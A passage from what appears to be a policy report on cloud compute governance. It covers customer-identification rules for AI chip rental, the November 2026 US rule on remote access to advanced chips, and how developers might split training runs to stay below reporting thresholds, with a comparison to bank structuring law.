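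The proposal did not say how large a model had to be to require a report. Commerce planned to define the technical conditions later and update them, although Biden's order had used 10^26 operations as its starting point. If a developer signed the contract on the day a 20-day training run began, a report 15 days later would have left officials five days to react before the run ended.

Every provider would have had to certify its identification programme to the department once a year. A provider that failed, even unintentionally, to keep such a programme or to report a large training run could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

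### California's computing-cluster section

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, dealt mainly with AI developers, but one section covered the companies that rented computers to them. It applied when a customer, American or foreign, used enough compute to train a "covered model", initially defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

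The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to check this information again before each later use on that scale. It would also have had to log the IP addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. It would have had to keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request.

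The bill defined a computing cluster as machines with a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at that speed threshold would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster one third as fast would take 87 days, which is not especially long for a frontier run, but its operator would have had no duties under this section. Biden's order used the same speed and network thresholds to decide which clusters their owners had to report, and Heim and colleagues pointed out that the order would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

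| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Commerce proposal, 2024 | SB 1047, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | Anyone above about the compute used for GPT-4 | Every foreign customer | Anyone using enough compute to train a covered model |
| Purpose of the work | Customer states it | Only in reports on large training runs | Operator records and assesses it |
| How long records last | No fixed period | Two years after last use or closure | Seven years |
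| Who sees them | Commerce, for high-risk customers | Commerce, for large foreign training runs | Attorney General, on request |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. That objection had little to do with the cluster section, but SB 53, the narrower frontier AI law California passed in 2025, left the section out and put the duties on developers.

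### Where matters stand in late 2026

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized its 2024 rule. Biden's AI order had instructed the department to collect reports on large training runs and to bring foreign resellers into the identification scheme, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The basic duty to identify foreign customers rested on Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could still revive that part of the rule without a new order.

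US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department did not regard renting out the same chips over the internet as an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that on 12 January the House of Representatives passed a bill, by 369 votes to 22, that would let the department control such remote access, require licences for it and punish violations. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the department could use this power only after a finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

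Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate companion to the House's Remote Access Security Act in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The research institute IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. After the House passed its bill, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. In mid-November 2026, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) still described the bill only as having passed the House. The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule the same month to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026).

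The Remote Access Security Act would let the department restrict customers, but would not require providers to keep particular records. A provider that needed a licence to serve some customers would have to identify them. It would have less reason to ask about American customers, and no reason to report how much compute they used.

The European Union's AI Act, like SB 53, mainly regulates whoever develops or supplies a model. A developer covered by either law has duties whether it rents or owns its chips, but neither law requires cloud providers to check whether the developer has told the truth.

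### What a small customer has to provide

Without a binding rule, US providers have mostly decided for themselves what to ask new customers. When Commerce first asked for comments on its plans in 2021, respondents said that providers had no uniform practice but normally required an email address and a payment method. Three years later, Heim and colleagues looked at the privacy policies of large and small providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Lambda Labs. The policies allowed providers to collect much more, such as telephone numbers, tax identifiers, government identity documents and device type.

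A privacy policy describes what a provider may collect, which can be more than it requires from every customer. Someone opening an account to rent one chip for an afternoon may well need little more than a working payment card. The card gives some assurance, since a bank has usually checked the person who holds it. But the provider can't tell from the card who controls a company that pays with it, and a stolen card identifies the wrong person.

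Larger customers probably face more questions, if only because the provider wants to be sure of getting paid. Egan and Heim thought that sales teams might already do something like a customer check on the largest orders. A credit check would show whether the customer in the example could afford $48 million, but not necessarily where the money came from or what the customer wanted to train.

### Cost and effectiveness

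In 2021, most commenters on Commerce's plans expected compliance to be expensive. The department replied that its standards would account for a provider's size, complexity and risks, and that providers with a good programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. An exemption would help a large company with a security department more than a small one, which would first have to create such a programme.

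Banks' experience suggests that the worry about cost was reasonable. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Their own scheme would be much cheaper because it would exclude nearly all customers. They expected it to affect only a few providers, mostly the size of Microsoft or Amazon, and at first only a handful of models. A small company that rented 10,000 chips to one developer would also have to comply, but it would have only that customer to investigate.

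Other respondents doubted the checks would work, because malicious hackers know how to get round identity verification. The software industry association SIIA (2024) and several allied groups made a similar objection to the 2024 proposal and wanted Commerce to rely more on providers' own anti-abuse programmes.

This is a strong objection to checking every foreign customer. A hacker may need only one server for a week, can pay for it with a stolen card, and can open another account as soon as the provider closes the first. A developer that wants 10,000 chips for 100 days cannot do that. It needs $48 million and has to negotiate the deal, which gives the provider time to investigate. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

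A government or a rich company could still set up a convincing front company with real money and real directors, or split its work among several such companies.

Allison and Triolo also doubt whether officials could use the information they received. Officials could not tell from the size of a foreign company's planned training run whether the resulting model would be dangerous. The reports would be more useful for deciding which developers to question than which runs to stop.

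SIIA's group also asked Commerce to consider the reports on AI training separately from the general identity checks, according to SIIA's announcement of the letter. The two parts raise different problems, and the stronger criticisms concern the first. Egan and Heim suggested a compromise in 2023, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones only above the threshold. That would preserve most of the benefit for AI oversight, but small providers would still bear the cost of the light checks.

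### Privacy and customers who leave

Heim and colleagues respond to the privacy objection by arguing that frontier training involves few companies and that laws such as the GDPR mainly protect individuals. Their argument holds for usage records but is less convincing for identity records, because Egan and Heim's list includes the home address and date of birth of everyone who owns a quarter of the customer. A provider that held such files on every leading developer's owners would be an attractive target for thieves.

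Foreign customers have another reason to object, since the information could reach the US government. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance of AI. Many Europeans already resented the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps US authorities obtain data stored abroad. SIIA's members feared that customers would trust American providers less, and some commenters in 2021 expected foreign customers to switch to providers outside the US.

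In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two thirds of a world cloud market worth roughly $180 billion, and a customer with a very large job could not easily get enough advanced chips from non-American providers. But a developer with a long-term plan could wait for another country to build the capacity. Heim and colleagues accept that if one country acts alone, the customers most worth watching may be the first to leave.

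The proposed solution is international agreement, perhaps with the United States and its allies selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. This would work as long as the sellers had the best chips. It would also cost American chipmakers sales and give countries that could not buy the chips more reason to develop their own.

Allison and Triolo prefer that developers report to their own governments, which would share some of the information with one another. American cloud companies would confirm that a developer had notified its government, but would not routinely send details of foreign training runs to the US government. A French developer might accept this more readily than reporting to the US Commerce Department. It would also avoid some of the difficulty with the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may tell US agencies but apparently not what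 they may tell foreign ones. However, it would depend on each government's willingness to ask difficult questions. Heim and colleagues expect some countries to attract AI companies by asking few, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes.

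## The US rule of November 2026 on renting advanced chips abroad

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of AI chips abroad without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), did this by regulating the chips rather than the rental. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will give Chinese companies access to a large number of them. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI, following a recent executive order.

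### Buying chips and renting them

Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced American chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company wants to install them. But before the new rule, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia from a Malaysian firm.

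The reason was a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that some Chinese developers rented chips this way, using remote access to train AI models. The best evidence comes from Tencent, one of the largest Chinese technology companies. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that every Chinese firm now had fewer advanced chips to use, however early it had begun renting or building data centres abroad. He expected the rule to affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Tencent would have had little reason to warn investors unless it depended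 on computers abroad, though Lau did not say how many chips were involved.

Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. This is weaker evidence of renting, because a company may build a data centre for its own use or for customers outside China.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast in October, before the rule came out, that remote access through overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

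Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under a different suspicion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If they did, Megaspeed was moving the chips themselves, which already required a licence. Checking who rents the chips would not necessarily reveal that some had been moved.

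### When a supplier needs a licence

The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It applies when the supplier has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide enough computing to a company from one of the listed countries. In export law, knowledge normally includes awareness that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule just by not asking.

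The listed countries are the more than 20 under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau. A company counts as coming from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Singapore subsidiary of Tencent would therefore count, but a Singapore company with a few Chinese shareholders would not.

The rule covers both direct and indirect access. If a Chinese developer rents through a reseller in Dubai, the data centre is still supplying the developer.

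Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that a supplier cannot avoid the rule by putting American chips inside a foreign-made computer. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this rule does not.

BIS will consider each licence application individually. It has not banned Chinese companies from renting chips, but a long wait for a licence could be almost as bad as a ban for a developer that needs the machines next month.

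The rule also reverses an old restriction on suppliers. The 1956 consent decree barred IBM from requiring customers to disclose what they would use a standard machine for. A company that sells AI chips abroad now has to find out who will use them, and sometimes for what purpose.

### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

A data centre crosses the threshold when it provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, to companies from the listed countries. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

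Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives 759.5, so 760 H100s exceed the threshold and 759 do not. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers:

| Chip | Peak operations per second | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 trillion, 16-bit | about 15,800 | about 760 |
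| AMD MI325X | 1,307 trillion, 16-bit | about 20,900 | about 575 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 trillion, 4-bit | about 60,000 | about 200 |

The B300 scores so highly because it is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running finished models. 200 B300s are about a third slower than 760 H100s at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A Chinese developer renting B300s therefore reaches the threshold with less training power.

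The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would have a TPP of about 160 million, 13 times the limit. California's vetoed bill would have covered only clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 130 times the speed of 760 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Renting 760 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour costs about $13 million, which many companies with no plans to build a frontier model could easily afford.

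TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips customers can use at once rather than on the total operations they perform. A provider can work out the figure from its list of machines and customers, without estimating utilisation.

The threshold is harder to apply to a provider with two unrelated Chinese customers, each using 400 H100s, because they exceed it only when counted together. The rule's introduction refers to supplying "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how to add up the computing power.

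### Linked data centres and later changes

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. If a provider serves a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia, the total is 12.64 million TPP. That puts the provider over the threshold if the sites are linked, but not if it runs them as separate systems, because each then has only 6.32 million.

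This test suits training, since a developer generally needs fast connections between chips to use them all for one run. It suits running a finished model less well, because separate sites can answer different users' questions without exchanging much data. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computers that serve customers from the listed countries separate from the rest.

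A data centre can also come under the rule long after its chips arrive. Suppose a Norwegian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and in 2027 wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. It would need a licence for the change of use, even though no chips move. A firm that had since bought the data centre would also need one, despite having no part in the original purchase.

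A provider therefore cannot rely on a single check when a customer opens an account. It needs to notice when the customer orders more chips, and presumably also when a Chinese company buys the customer, since that changes the customer's ultimate parent.

### Services that already existed

Data centres already providing computing above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat could work even where American officials cannot easily fine the operator, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will lose customers to those that can. Independent bureaux depended on IBM for new computers in much the same way.

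The operator must have the licence by the deadline, so applying in time may not be enough. Comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before the deadline. That leaves BIS little time to change anything before operators have to decide whether to drop their Chinese customers. Some shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day allowance.

An operator may also hesitate to apply, since BIS might read the full description of its service and then argue that the service had been unlawful from the beginning. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The legal position was already confusing before the rule. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming the licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms, but did not require genuine data-centre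 operators to stop their ongoing work if they otherwise complied with the regulations (BIS 2026).

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products a shop shows its customers or the posts a social network shows its users. BIS reasons that these systems threaten national security less than advanced AI models do.

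The exemption matters because some of the largest Chinese AI developers also run shops and social networks. Alibaba is an online retailer, and Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat. Either could have a good reason to rent thousands of chips for recommendations, and could use the same chips to train a language model.

For these customers, the provider has to know what the work is as well as check ownership. A provider that rents out bare machines can judge the work only from the customer's description and the pattern of use. It might recognise a recommender serving millions of shoppers, but it would find it harder to tell what kind of model a customer was training.

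### Ownership checks and records

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

The provider should therefore investigate more than the licence test covers. If a Chinese investor owns 15 per cent of a Singapore developer, the provider should find out about the stake, even though it does not make the developer's ultimate parent Chinese. Egan and Heim set the threshold at 25 per cent ownership or substantial control, but they would have checked every very large customer. Under the November rule, a provider can largely stop investigating once it is satisfied that nobody from a listed country owns or controls the customer or any company the customer is renting for.

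BIS had already made customer checks a condition of some sales. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set licensing terms for exporting chips such as the H200 to China. The company receiving them had to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese data centre could therefore, in principle, buy the chips lawfully but have to check its own customers as a condition of the US licence.

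The November rule also amends Part 762 of the export regulations, which has long required people involved in exports to keep documents such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, generally for five years. In the new rule's summary, BIS announces duties of due diligence and, for some exports, reporting, but does not mention a duty to log how much computing each customer uses.

A careful provider would keep such a log anyway. To show that it had stayed below the threshold, it would need to know who owned each customer, how many chips the customer could use, the chips' TPP and the dates of access. It would not need to record utilisation or total FLOP. The rule therefore gives providers a strong reason to keep good identity records for all their large customers, but only partial records of usage.

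When applying for a licence, an American company that runs a data centre abroad may have to tell BIS about a customer. The Stored Communications Act allows this disclosure if the customer consents. A customer that wants the licence will probably agree, and the provider can decline to rent to one that refuses because it would rather stay unknown.

### Data centres inside the United States

The rule almost certainly does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Its text is slightly confusing, because the summary refers to "overseas data centers" while the description of the new control refers to data centres "wherever located". However, the rule requires a licence only for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. If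 Nvidia sells chips to an American provider that installs them in Virginia, none of these happens.

"Wherever located" probably means any foreign country, including close American allies. BIS's announcement (2026) supports this reading, since it describes the target as remote computing through data centres "in third countries". Wiley likewise concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

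If a provider ran American and foreign sites as one linked system, the American chips might count towards the threshold. For example, if a Chinese customer used 400 H100s in Virginia and 400 in Malaysia through such a system, the supplier of the Malaysian chips might then need a licence, though the American chips still would not need one.

Oddly for a national security rule, the new control does not cover the data centres that US officials could inspect most easily. The Remote Access Security Act would cover them more directly by letting the Commerce Department control remote access itself. Commerce's 2024 proposal would at least have required American providers to identify such customers.

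### Five countries, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted after delivery to be higher than normal. The requirement applies regardless of the size of the shipment or the nationality of the eventual user, but shipments to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports them. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

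An American provider in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without the country licence. But it would still need a licence to rent 760 H100s to Tencent, because the exemption does not cover the remote-access control.

The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. That gives Malaysia, for example, a reason to watch its data centres, but a government can only do this well if it knows who the centres' customers are.

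The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued under the Biden administration in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Diffusion Rule set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and new controls on the weights of closed AI models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Most companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

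The rescission removed the separate export control category for model weights, but export controls still restrict the machines that produce the weights. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of a provision that applies American controls to foreign-made chips based on US technology. Without that reach, a chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia might escape the new rule, because it would never have been in the United States.

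### Reactions

BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment, relying on a 2018 export-control law. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS will still have to decide the licence applications and explain the rule's unclear parts.

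The rule's timing was partly due to events at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and analysts expected his resignation to make the government stricter about chip exports.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia had already told cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. This test is much looser than the government's. A provider with $1 billion in annual revenue could earn $490 million from Chinese customers and still pass. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 28,000 chips running all year.

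The Chinese government called the new rule "economic coercion". James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, thought it would cut off a huge part of Chinese firms' access to compute, because they still depended heavily on Nvidia's best chips. Lau expected Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run and said the industry was progressing quickly.

If Lau is right, the rule may slow Chinese developers for a few years and then leave American officials knowing less about them. A foreign provider with American chips has a reason to answer questions from BIS that a Chinese provider with Chinese chips doesn't have. Heim and colleagues had the same worry about one country checking customers on its own, although here the government intends to turn many customers away.

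### Ownership rather than danger

BIS justifies the rule by what advanced models could do, citing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But whether a licence is needed depends mainly on who owns the customer. A Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s in Norway to analyse X-rays is over the threshold. The remote-access control does not apply to a French developer that rents 50,000 of them in the same building for a frontier training run.

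The French developer would not have to report the run, describe its safety tests or explain what the model was for. The Chinese hospital group's provider would have to apply for a licence even if the group never trained a model, because the threshold concerns access to chips and the rule covers running models as well as training them. BIS could consider the group's harmless purpose when reviewing that application, but would have no comparable occasion to consider the French developer's purpose.

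## Whether a customer can stay small enough to escape notice

Most customers below any threshold are there because their work is small, but some could have divided a large job into parts and rented chips for each part separately. An overseer can ignore a university laboratory with a modest project, provided that modest projects stay harmless, but not a frontier developer whose rentals look like those of forty such laboratories.

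### What 758 chips can do

The US rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million TPP, and a block of 758 H100s falls just below it. At 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the block does about 3 × 10^17. At that rate, it would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

No developer would wait ten years for a model that rivals will surpass within a year. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, or 43 such blocks.

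| Job | H100s | Time | Bill at $2 per chip-hour | Bill at $5 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 758 | 13 months | $14 million | $35 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 758 | Over ten years | $140 million | $350 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 90 days | $140 million | $350 million |
| One block's share of that 90-day run | 758 | 90 days | $3.3 million | $8.2 million |

The $2 price is an assumption, and the $5 price comes from Heim and Egan (2023), *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department. The bill depends on the number of chip-hours, so a customer saves nothing by renting fewer chips for longer.

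A customer that paid $3.3 million for one block would not look like a frontier developer, because the block does 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the lower legal threshold. But the customer would not be anonymous. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider because chips were scarce, so a customer renting 43 blocks separately might have had to negotiate 43 times.

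The period over which a provider counts a customer's compute also matters. One block does about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 365 days. If a rule reset each customer's total every year, a customer could run a block continuously and its recorded total would never reach 10^25 FLOP, although its actual total would pass that figure in the thirteenth month.

### Accounts, providers, shell companies and resellers

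The crudest way to split a job is to open several accounts with one provider. The provider then holds all the evidence. Its identity records may show the same payment card or contact details on several accounts, and its usage records may show the accounts starting and stopping together. A provider that looked for such matches would probably find most of them, but providers have little commercial reason to look.

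When a developer splits a job among several providers, each provider's records are accurate but incomplete, as each bureau's were when Computech spread its customers' work over several bureaux. The developer's own books show the total, but without access to them, someone has to add up the usage records of all the providers.

Heim and Egan proposed that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. To limit what competitors learn about one another, they suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two providers find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. A provider would learn that its customer was also a heavy user elsewhere.

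Comparing lists of customers approaching the threshold would let providers catch a developer that put half of a large run with each of two providers, but not one that split a 10^26 run into 43 blocks with different providers. Each block would be only 2.3 per cent of the run, so no provider would regard its customer as approaching the threshold. To catch that developer, providers would have to compare lists of everyone above about 2 per cent of the threshold, which would include many more ordinary businesses.

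Comparing customer names also fails if a developer rents each part of the job through a different shell company, which is a company with little or no business of its own that someone else uses to hold money or sign contracts. The useful records are then those of ownership and funding. A company registry may hold the ownership record, and so may the provider if it has checked the customer thoroughly. Banks hold the funding records. The developer has to get $140 million to its shell companies, and a common source of money is harder to disguise than a common owner.

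Heim and Egan expected ownership checks to add little work because a US law taking effect in January 2024 would already require most companies to report their owners to the government. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from that requirement, so the law no longer saves much of the work they expected it to.

When a developer rents compute through a reseller, the provider sees the developer's work only as part of the reseller's larger total. The reseller holds the identity and usage records that would reveal the developer, and the provider can get them only if its contract or the law gives it a right to ask for them. Even where a rule covers indirect access, as the November rule does, the records would be slow to obtain and hard to verify through a chain of two or three resellers in different countries.

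A split training run also leaves a record in network traffic, because its parts have to exchange results and each provider can see how much data leaves its building and when. An ordinary training cluster sends little data outside, but a cluster doing one part of a split run would send out large updates at regular intervals. A single provider might notice this pattern and ask about it, but it would need the other providers' traffic records to establish that the same updates were arriving at 42 other sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) described methods for detecting this kind of splitting as still preliminary, and suggested combining customer checks, workload monitoring and mechanisms on the chips.

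### Counting by customer, by owner or by data centre

Any threshold needs a rule about whose chips to add together. The simplest rule adds up everything rented by one customer, meaning the company that signed the contract. A rule based on ultimate ownership adds up everything rented by all companies with the same parent. Under the November rule, ownership determines which customers count, but their computing power is then added up separately for each data centre.

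| Situation | By customer | By ultimate owner | By data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 subsidiaries of one developer rent a block each in one building | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| One developer rents a block in its own name from each of 43 providers | Catches it only if providers combine their records | Catches it only if providers combine their records | Misses it |
| 43 unrelated small firms rent a block each in one building | Ignores them, correctly | Ignores them, correctly | Raises a false alarm |
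| 43 shell companies with separate nominal owners rent a block each in 43 buildings | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Counting by ultimate owner is the best of the three methods for finding a developer that splits its work, but it requires honest ownership records and someone who can see usage across providers. Counting by data centre requires neither, because the operator of one building can add up the usage there alone. That probably makes it easier to enforce abroad, where US officials cannot expect a national register of cloud customers.

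The drawback is that a developer can stay below the threshold in every building. The November rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, but that wording fits one operator with several connected sites much better than 43 unrelated operators whose only link is a customer. If the customer connects the sites itself over the internet, an operator may not know that its data centre is linked to any other.

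A false alarm is also less serious than a missed run. If 43 small firms share a building, an official can check the provider's list and see within a day or two that they are unrelated. When a run is missed, no provider has sent a list, so the official has nothing to check.

### Training one model at separate sites

Splitting a training run helps a developer only if the parts can still produce one model. In ordinary training, the chips work on different batches of examples and combine their results after every batch, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

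A method called DiLoCo reduces communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, instead of one, before the sites combine their changes. In the original experiments, this reduced the model's quality only slightly. Developers can also send less data each time by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes.

By 2026 several groups had used such methods to train models over the internet, and some let anyone with a suitable computer join. *Agora* (2026) describes an open run by Pluralis that lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and produced an 8-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports another open run, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as comparable models trained in ordinary data centres. That run was substantially larger, in both parameters and compute, than earlier runs of this kind.

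These runs were still small beside frontier training:

| Run | Total FLOP | Time on one block of 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 3.1 × 10^22 | Just over a day |
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | 6 × 10^22 | Two days |
| Top of Epoch AI's range for internet runs, late 2025 | 6 × 10^23 | 23 days |
| Legal threshold | 10^25 | 13 months |
| Legal threshold | 10^26 | Over ten years |

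Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet in late 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in these internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. However, Pluralis's 2026 run used less compute than the earlier INTELLECT-1, so not every new project is following the trend.

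Epoch AI doubts that internet projects will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found, Templar, did about 9 × 10^17 operations a second, as much as three of the 758-chip blocks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had the computing power of about eight blocks at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the lower threshold but well below the higher one.

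This is much less reassuring about a rich developer that wants to hide. A customer with $140 million would not need volunteers, because it would rent its chips in good data centres. Bandwidth would be the problem for a developer with rented blocks, but Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth will not limit the size of such runs soon.

Splitting the training run would still waste compute. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is about equivalent to cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss grows at the same rate beyond eight sites, 43 blocks would do the useful work of about 21. To make up for this, the developer would need about 107 blocks, since each added block would reduce efficiency further. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $350 million, two and a half times as much as training in one place.

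Newer methods may reduce the penalty for splitting training across sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets each site work at its own pace, so a failure at one does not stop the others, and reports results comparable to standard training at several model sizes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a test in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, matched training in a single data centre. That test was far smaller than training a frontier model across 43 sites, but the result makes it risky to rely on the penalty to deter evasion.

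Honest companies also have reasons to train across several sites. A single site may not get enough electricity, for example. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an illustrative run drawing 10 gigawatts from about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, although it forecasts that developers will first build single sites of several gigawatts. Customers may also use several clouds at once to get cheap spare capacity or guard against failures. An overseer therefore cannot treat a run at several sites as evidence of evasion. If such runs become common, a developer trying to escape notice will also have an innocent explanation for its traffic.

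*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training continues to scale, authorities could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade. That seems plausible for an authority that watches buildings, but one that follows contracts and payments would be better able to detect them, because 107 blocks in 107 places leave more paperwork than one large cluster.

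### The $10,000 currency report

For half a century, American banks have dealt with customers who split transactions to escape notice. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the Treasury rules that followed it require banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A bank must also add together several transactions in one day if it knows they are for the same person.

At first it was unclear whether structuring was illegal, because each deposit was below the reporting threshold and the bank broke no rule by not reporting it. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions in order to evade the report, even if the money was legally obtained.

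*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) showed how hard it was to define the purpose. Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash to pay part of it. The casino told him it would have to report the cash, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that splitting the money to avoid a report was a crime. Congress changed the law the same year, so that prosecutors had to prove only that a person meant to evade the report.

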